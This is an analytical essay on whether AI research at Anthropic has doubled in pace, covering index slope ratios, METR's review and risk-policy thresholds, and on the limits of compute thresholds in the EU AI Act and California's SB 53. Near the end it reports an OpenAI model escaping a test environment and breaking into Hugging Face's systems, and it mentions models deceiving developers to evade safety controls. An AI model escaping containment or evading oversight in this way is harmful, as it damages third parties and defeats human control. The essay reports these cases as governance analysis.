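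### A procedure for the analyst

Fixing the rules before anyone scores the next model helps, because the analyst then cannot choose them to suit its result. Fixing a single analysis is not enough, because, as Steegen et al. point out, an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when made in advance. The analyst can instead commit to the whole set of combinations, in roughly these steps.

1. State the claim with a number, such as "the slope ratio is above 1" or "the slope ratio is above 2", and say which results would count against it.
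2. List the defensible choices, and ask someone who doubts the claim to add to the list. Leave out mistakes and duplicates, and analyse different questions separately.
3. Save the data and code. Write down which models will enter, at which settings and with how many attempts, and how many later models must fit the new trend before the change counts as confirmed.
4. Run all the combinations. Report the full range of results and the choices that move them most, along with a bootstrap interval for each main version.
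5. Remove each model, developer and family of benchmarks in turn, and report the smallest set whose removal reverses the claim.
6. Repeat the analysis at past dates with the tables saved at the time, and on simulated histories without a change, including any search for the best breakpoint.
7. When the next model arrives, apply the rules as written and publish the result either way. If the rules turn out to be faulty, report the results under both the old and the new ones.

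## When a company's risk threshold depends on an index

Fixing the rules in advance matters most when the analyst has something to lose from the answer, as Anthropic does. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Much of the evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold comes from the AECI, which the company builds partly from benchmarks and models that outsiders cannot see.

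### What the threshold requires

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this might mean either that capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the threshold concerns capabilities and not productivity, according to Anthropic's notes on the policy's versions (2026). The notes on the next two versions, which run to late May, list no further change to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. This could be the April clarification.

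Anthropic clarified what the threshold meant on 2 April and published its judgement of Claude Mythos Preview against it on 7 April. Staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. Anthropic also took seriously an estimate that the model made its staff four times as productive, which would have put the company well past the threshold if the threshold had been about productivity. Anthropic says the new wording did not significantly change the policy's substance. The 2025 version supports this, because its phrase "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" describes models rather than staff. Still, it would have been better to settle the definition before anyone had used the model.

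For a model to cross the threshold, capabilities must be progressing at least twice as fast as the baseline, and AI must be the cause. An index can help show whether progress has sped up and by how much. It can't identify the cause, because the trend line looks the same whether an AI or a human found a better training method.

The baseline is also hard to measure, because neither index has much data on progress from 2018 to 2021. Anthropic has existed only since 2021, and the earliest record-setters in Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis date from December of that year. Analysts therefore compare recent progress with a later period, which may already have been fast. On the public ECI, progress after April 2024 was 1.85 times as fast as before. If Anthropic's models had sped up by the same factor in 2024, a further speed-up by a factor of only 1.1 would bring the total to 2.04. But if nostalgebraist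 is right that Anthropic's own speed-up came in late 2025, its earlier trend is a reasonable stand-in for the older pace. A literal reading of the baseline could therefore make doubling easy to reach, and whether the threshold was met would then depend on what caused the speed-up.

### A bend with one model at the end of it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported that the model's gains were above the company's previous trend. Anthropic fitted a two-segment line to its models' AECI scores, using three different breakpoints, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. All three ratios show a speed-up, but not all show a doubling.

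One strong model at the end of a series tends to produce a wide range like this. As in the earlier example with six models, the ratio rises as the breakpoint moves later, which probably explains much of the 4.3. Averaging the three ratios would be a mistake because they all describe the same jump.

Anthropic also refitted the index on subsamples containing 80% of the benchmarks, ran ablations (refits with some of the data removed), and named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The subsamples can show whether the result depends on a few tests but, like the random removals Ho and colleagues tried, they barely change the mix of subjects. Suppose an index has 40 benchmarks, 20 of them on programming. A random 80% subsample keeps 32, and in about 95% of draws, 14 to 18 of those are on programming. Testing an index with only a quarter of its benchmarks on programming would require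 choosing the benchmarks deliberately.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold because the gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research. It did not base this conclusion on the slope. The dates give it some support, since Mythos Preview could hardly have contributed much to its own training before staff had access to it, and any help from AI must therefore have come from weaker models. The card also gives the results of a staff survey and examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Those examples concern whether the model could replace researchers, which is a harder test than whether it can speed them up. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

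Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, was back on the earlier trend. This counts against a lasting bend, but less than it might seem to. Todd's figure of about six months of progress in 2.2 months, a ratio of 2.7, would put Mythos Preview nearly four months ahead of the trend. A model on the old trend could therefore come out nearly four months later and still score lower. A frontier-only filter would then drop Opus 4.7 and leave the bend unchanged, whereas a fit to every model would shrink it. Mythos Preview's lead could also be a one-off gain from size, if it was a larger kind of model than the Opus series.

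Todd said the model looked more ordinary on the public ECI because that index uses a different mix of tests, but a reader replied that both results come from the same data, Anthropic's own AECI scores. If so, the disagreement comes from how people drew the trend line rather than the mix of tests.

Later models made the jump harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz reports that the speed-up was 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. These estimates are lower than most of the April range but rest on more models. That pattern would be expected if the first surprising score came partly from luck or size and partly from a real change of pace.

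### What METR found with access to the company

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the estimate already quoted, that AECI scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different choices of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The upper ends of the two ranges are close, but the lower end of the second is almost no speed-up. Someone who saw only the 95% interval would think a ratio of 1.2 was all but ruled out.

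METR's overall judgement was less precise than its main fit. Mowshowitz reports it as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's comparison in calendar time, which is that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The policy's similar phrase, "two years into one", refers to different years, as only about 15 months of METR's period fall within 2018 to 2024.

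When METR included all developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference could come from either past or present rates of improvement. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and the industry's by 13.6, and both now rise by 19. The ratio is then 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry. Anthropic would have been catching up, perhaps by adopting training methods that OpenAI already had in 2024. Alternatively, suppose both used to rise by 10 points a year, and Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 and the industry's by 14. In that case, something has happened at Anthropic that has not happened elsewhere, or has not yet shown up in other companies' released models.

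These explanations have different consequences for the threshold. A company can catch up without help from AI, but if AI were the cause, we would expect the company that uses it heavily in its own research to progress faster than others. Plotting each developer's slope before and after October 2025 would help distinguish the explanations. The relevant ratio also depends on the policy's wording. The 2025 version measured progress by the world's most capable model, which is closer to the industry-wide figure of 1.4. A company that wanted to know how fast its own risks are growing would look at its own models and use 1.9.

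METR gave two reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. The speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, or the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent slope look too steep. The first concerns the validity of the benchmarks, so testing more models on them would not resolve it.

### Models that only the company can see

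METR's data included three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Including them raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, ruled out a single step at Mythos as the whole explanation.

Leaving out unreleased models creates a selection effect, because companies decide what to release for reasons such as safety and cost as well as capability. Mythos Preview is a borderline case because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. A strict "public models only" rule would exclude it, even though it started the argument.

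But putting unreleased models in can create a false acceleration if they enter only at the end. Suppose a developer's capabilities rise by a steady 15 points a year and each model comes out four months after its training ends. The public trend also rises by 15 points a year, four months behind. Now an analyst adds one internal model that finished training today. It sits 5 points above the public trend, so the gain over the last year looks like 20 points instead of 15, and the slope ratio is 1.33 although nothing has sped up. The false ratio, measured from the first point to the last, is

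1 + (delay before release)/(length of the later period)

Models' release would have to be delayed by nearly 11 months for this effect alone to produce a ratio of 1.9 over one year. That is a long delay in an industry where the lead on the ECI changes about every seven weeks. The effect could more easily explain the 12% rise from 1.7 to 1.9, because it multiplies any real speed-up and a rise of that size needs a delay of only about six weeks.

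The remedy is to date every model by the end of its training, and to include old internal models on the same terms as new ones. METR had one older internal model, called Unreleased 2022. A single early model can matter a good deal, as GPT-3.5 did in the public data. An early model that scored well for its date would raise the start of the earlier line, flatten that line and increase the ratio, while one that scored badly would do the opposite.

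### Whether AI is the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and Anthropic likewise attributed most of the recent gains to algorithms in its December post on compute. METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that AI's share had grown over time. Ruling out training compute removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but better human ideas, better data, more staff and more computing power for experiments remain possible explanations. METR had evidence on these questions that is not public.

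Productivity figures are the most quoted evidence and probably the weakest. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure that staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of four times for Mythos Preview. For even that to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings and thinking included, without AI, which Redwood Research considered very unlikely. The doubling since Mythos 5 is better evidence than either figure alone, because it would still hold if staff always exaggerated by the same factor. But the people who get early access to the best model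 may also be the ones who have most use for it.

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports, but requires a judgment about how much output a line of code represents. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) found that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality and concision is the obvious one to question first, because AI can write more lines than a task needs.

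Even a true doubling of researchers' output would not double progress. In early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data. On those shares, if compute and data kept growing at their old pace, algorithms would have to improve 2.25 to 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double.

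Direct records of who does the work are consistent with AI contributing late but increasingly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a company index on which AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of the task from a high-level request, with human oversight. Claude led 26% of the measured research work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The faster trend in METR's fit begins in October 2025, so AI-led work can explain little of the speedup in the first months. AI could have helped in smaller ways earlier, and it now takes part in more than 90% of the work.

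The share of the speed-up that AI must have caused depends on the size of the speed-up. If the measured pace is r times the old one and AI caused a share s of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + s × (r − 1) times the old one.

| Measured ratio | AI caused half the increase | AI caused three quarters | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
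| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

At METR's central estimate, AI could not have doubled the pace even if it caused all of the increase. At the top of the interval, AI would have doubled the pace if it caused 56% of the increase.

This arithmetic assumes that progress without AI would have continued at its old rate. If improvements were becoming harder to find, and the pace without AI would have dropped to 0.8 of the old one, then a measured speedup of 1.9 would mean that AI had multiplied progress by 2.4. If a boom in human research had raised the pace without AI, the multiple would be below 1.9. Progress can therefore be twice as fast as before without being twice as fast as it would be without AI, and vice versa. Anthropic has used both comparisons. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would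 be without AI.

### What the public cannot check

METR (2026) found that the company's earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the task-based tests were saturated. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agree, up to 17% of the workforce could disagree. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that came later.

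METR judged the August report less favourably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read both the private and public versions of the report, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Based on METR's findings and the policy's text, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, but others on the team were less sure.

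Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

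This seriously limits robustness checks, because outsiders cannot drop a benchmark from the AECI and refit it, date the internal models differently, or test a choice METR did not consider. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers only the choices METR tried. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it accepts free access and usage, and it published a finding inconvenient for Anthropic shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing. These are reasons to trust METR's honesty, but they are no substitute for being able to redo the analysis.

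Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to state exactly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, arguing that details of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for a table of dated AECI scores, which would let others test the slope ratio and reveal little about how Anthropic achieved it.

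McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, promised a further report within weeks, with the company's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against the policy. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic would need to specify in the report which years count as the baseline, whether the comparison is with the past or with a world without AI, and whose models define the frontier.

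### Which side of two

The published estimates fall on both sides of the line.

| Estimate | Ratio | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, lowest of three breakpoints | 1.86 | Below two |
| Mythos Preview card, highest of three breakpoints | 4.3 | Above two |
| Todd's reading of the jump to Mythos Preview | 2.7 | Above two |
| Opus 5.5 card | 1.5 or more | Open |
| Haiku card | About 1.7 | Below two |
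| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 | Below two, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Below two |
| METR, range over choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Both |

Most of the estimates clearly above two depend heavily on one model or on a late breakpoint. Using more models or more developers lowers the ratio, and adding the internal models raises it part of the way back. The conclusion that the rate of progress at Anthropic has doubled is therefore not robust. The conclusion that progress has sped up is fairly robust, although the lowest of METR's analyses shows very little speedup.

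Two other choices could change every estimate in the table. Measuring against a slower period before 2024 would raise the estimates, quite possibly all of them above two. Counting only the part of the speed-up that AI caused would lower them, and METR's central estimate would then be below two unless progress without AI would have slowed. People may therefore agree about the data but disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, because they interpret the policy's comparison differently.

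### What a rule could do when the range straddles the line

A threshold of "two" is incomplete unless the company also specifies how sure it must be that the threshold has been crossed. METR's interval runs from 0.79 to 1.47 times its central estimate. If later intervals have the same proportions, three simple rules would take effect at very different points.

| Precautions begin when | Central estimate needed | Met by METR's estimate |
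|---|---|---|
| The top of the interval reaches two | About 1.4 | Yes |
| The central estimate reaches two | 2.0 | No |
| The bottom of the interval reaches two | About 2.5 | No |

If precautions required proof that the threshold had been crossed, a company would gain from measuring badly, because poor data widen the uncertainty interval and so postpone the precautions. Requiring the company to rule out a crossing instead gives it a reason to measure better and disclose more, because poor data then bring the precautions forward.

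Anthropic has taken a similar approach before. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had committed to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That commitment depended on comparing two models, which is much easier than estimating how fast research is going.

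How much certainty to require depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Precautions are worth taking if

p × (harm from missing a crossing) > (1 − p) × (cost of needless precautions)

Treating METR's interval as a probability distribution with the same skew gives about a 40% chance that the ratio exceeds two. Precautions then make sense if missing a crossing would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If AI caused only three quarters of the increase, the measured ratio would have to exceed 2.33. The chance of that is about 15%, so a missed crossing would have to be nearly six times as bad as a false alarm for precautions to make sense. That is not a demanding condition for a threshold about runaway AI research, at least for modest precautions such as an outside review or closer monitoring. It might be demanding for a long pause in development.

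That suggests tying different precautions to different levels of evidence. Extra monitoring could begin when the company can no longer rule out a doubling, and the more burdensome measures could begin when the central estimate exceeds a doubling. METR's complaint about the February report also supports this approach, since a single threshold at full automation or at a doubling ignores the risk from a large acceleration just below it.

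Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it believes a particular crossing should not count. Otherwise the company can always find a reason afterwards to discount a crossing, and the threshold does not constrain it. Mythos Preview is a difficult case for this view. The index did bend, but the policy had been about acceleration by AI from the start, so a finding that humans had made the advances was a legitimate reason not to count the crossing. However, only Anthropic could check that finding. A rule could address this by counting a measured doubling as a crossing unless an outside reviewer with full access decides that something other than AI caused it.

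The rule also needs a condition for ending precautions. A company that reacted to the Mythos Preview card in April and relaxed when Opus 4.7 returned to the trend would have had to reverse itself again by autumn. Keeping the precautions until several later frontier models fit the old trend would avoid this, but the precautions would last some months longer than necessary. Reacting too late also becomes a more serious mistake as progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, a six-month wait for more data allows as much progress as the policy's authors were used to seeing in a year.

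## Training compute as a threshold

A legal limit on training compute avoids most of the arguments about slopes and baselines. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, and nobody has to agree on a list of benchmarks. But compute is only a stand-in for the abilities that lawmakers worry about, and outsiders rarely know how much was used.

### The cut-offs and the reasons for them

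The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

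Under Recital 111 of the Act, compute is a relevant approximation of capability, given the state of the art in 2024, and regulators should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission explained at the time that 10^25 would cover the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above this threshold must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state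 regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Each violation can cost such a developer up to $1 million. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The version of New York's law that the legislature first passed in 2025 also used 10^26 operations.

That figure goes back at least to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. The figure was above the estimated compute of every model then known. Regulators therefore based both numbers on the compute of the leading models, and nobody had observed models changing their behaviour at either level.

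### Whether anything changes at the line

The best pooled evidence comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared capability with training compute inside three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The formula is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The points looked roughly linear, and k averaged 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the ECI, wherever the model starts. Going from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations takes a model across California's line and adds less than one point.

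However, a straight line fitted to these families could easily miss a break in the trend, because only the largest LLaMA 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold, and none is above California's. Earlier abilities appeared at different amounts of compute for different developers, which is a stronger reason to doubt that a particular ability appears at 10^26 FLOP for everyone. For example, GPT-3 learned three-digit arithmetic with about a fifth of the compute that LaMDA needed. All of this evidence concerns benchmark scores, which don't measure how the risk of harm varies with compute.

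### How a model gets its number

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from it takes four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula includes only the parameters used.

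The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Both methods are straightforward for the developer, who has the records, but an outsider usually has to guess several of the inputs.

Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, then revised the guess when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. The compute row below applies the formula to Nesov's figures.

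| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute by the formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |

No single input changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of four, to below California's threshold. The parameter count affects the total both directly and through the amount of training text, which Nesov assumes a developer chooses in proportion to the model's size.

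The number format in the last row affects the hardware estimate. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8 bits, and an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in BF16 and twice as many in FP8. At 40% utilisation for 12 weeks, 25,000 chips using BF16 perform 7.3 × 10^25 operations, and 50,000 using FP8 perform 2.9 × 10^26. Even with the correct chip count, assuming the wrong format would make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Nesov puts this factor at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The close agreement between the two methods here is weak confirmation, since Nesov adjusted the inputs together to fit what Anthropic had disclosed.

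### An estimate on both sides of the line

Suppose an outsider estimates that training a model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, so the conclusion that the model exceeds it is robust. California's threshold falls within the range, so the estimate can't show whether the model exceeds it.

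If the factor of three marks a 95% interval, and errors on a logarithmic scale follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model's true training compute is below 10^26 is about 11%. If it marks only one standard deviation, the chance is about 26%. Both figures assume that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. A bias shared across estimates can change these figures more than wide error bars do. If estimates of this kind tend to be four times too high, as Nesov's apparently was, the best guess falls to 5 × 10^25 and the 11% becomes 89%.

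### What counts as training

The EU's recital counts compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If pretraining took 7.3 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 40% of that, the model would cross 10^26. An outsider who estimated compute from the model's exact size and pretraining text would still place it below that threshold.

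The usual formula also works badly for reinforcement learning. During this training, the model generates many attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most of them. Developers seldom publish the number of attempts, so this part of the compute total is often a guess.

Synthetic data creates a bigger gap. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller one. Generating them takes about 10^24 operations, or 1% of California's cut-off, even if the larger model's own training took far more than 10^26. The smaller model can gain some of the larger one's ability while almost none of the compute behind that ability counts toward the threshold. New York's original bill addressed this by also covering some models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. Nesov guesses that Claude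 Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on outputs from Mythos 5's base model. If so, its own training compute understates the compute needed to make it.

### Most of 2026's Claude models

Anthropic published its figures on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on pretraining loss. IT之家 reported from the post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish added that they include models that advanced the frontier and that outsiders commonly overestimate how much compute they used. backslashN writes that McCandlish also confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning.

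"Most" refers to the number of releases, so a company that releases many small models and a few very large ones could truthfully say the same. The remark about the frontier rules out the most trivial reading, but it doesn't show that the strongest models were below the threshold. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10^26 operations. A single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under SB 53, but the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies only to models that are themselves above it.

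Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that a limit on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning. A compute limit that includes the compute used for reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem but still misses any gain from using the same compute more efficiently.

According to IT之家, Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability benchmarks such as the ECI, applied after all training is finished, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Kaplan also wants companies to track how much AI speeds up research, admit resident outside auditors, and wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Using capability benchmarks and tracking research speedup would bring back the disputes over benchmark selection and slope ratios that a count of operations avoids. The waiting period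 would require agreement on which models are new enough to count, but it would not need an index.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Ho and colleagues also used their formula to estimate algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 units a year. Dividing this by k, which is 0.168, gives the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the compute needed, so the compute itself falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The table shows how the requirement falls for a capability that once needed 10^26 operations, using the average and two of the three families.

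| Source of k | Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| Average of three families | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

The estimates differ almost entirely because they take k from different model families, and each family has only four models, all from one company. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they include the error in each trend, their estimates range from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year. They also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they did not have the data to test this.

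Anthropic's disclosure suggests another possible error, in the estimates of each model's training compute that the calculation uses. If those estimates were accurate for older models but four times too high for models released two years later, the true yearly gain would be twice as large, or about 12-fold. This is only a possibility, because the data end in 2025, before the models Anthropic described.

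Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a cut-off of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their data. At sixfold a year, the change roughly makes up for the 14 months since Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, and another 15 months would undo it.

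### An incident that the law missed

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts that in the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish says reliance on the 10^26 training-compute cut-off left the incident outside regulation.

A lower compute threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 also sets a high bar for what developers must report. A loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, but a break-in at another company may not involve such deception. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could get past a third party's security, which would address this gap more directly than changing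 the threshold.

In June 2025, an expert report commissioned by California warned about relying on size and advised also using other factors, such as risk evaluations and how widely people use a model (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). SB 53 became law three months later with compute and revenue as its main tests.

### A poor measure of risk, and perhaps still a useful filter

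In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from a year earlier. By the standard formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

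Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler were more favourable to compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imprecise proxy but argued that it is still the best first filter, because it correlates with capability, is easy to quantify, and is known before a model exists. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford large runs. In their view, a threshold should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, and the precautions required should then depend on tests of those models.

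The 2026 evidence supports Hooker's main prediction. Within a year of a threshold taking effect, models that advanced the frontier were below it, even though lawmakers had intended it to cover frontier models. The evidence also weakens Heim and Koessler's case for a filter at 10^26, because a filter can tolerate false alarms much better than misses. The next test will catch a false alarm, but nobody examines a missed model again. Their argument for some compute filter still holds, because a developer knows a model's operation count earlier and more exactly than any capability score. But the threshold has to be lowered regularly, and the rules need another way to cover models below it. The EU has the power to designate such models, but SB 53 provides no equivalent.

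Lowering the threshold also has a limit. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and fell sixfold a year would reach 10^23 in about two and a half years, and the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. A revenue test like California's would exempt small developers, even one with a dangerous model.

California's proposed next step relies less on the size of a training run. The state's 16 November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that licensed independent organisations test models against state standards, though the recommendations need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing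 power they use to automate AI development. Unlike the training compute of one finished model, that figure would be relevant to the causes of a speed-up.

Compute limits are harder to make work in proposed international agreements, which would monitor large clusters of chips to stop anyone from secretly building a dangerous model. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for such plans. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods need a third as much, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Under the assumptions above, that is about 34,000 H100s running for 12 weeks, which would be hard to hide. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, matching the model in the same 12 weeks would take about 5,700 chips after one year and fewer than 1,000 after two.
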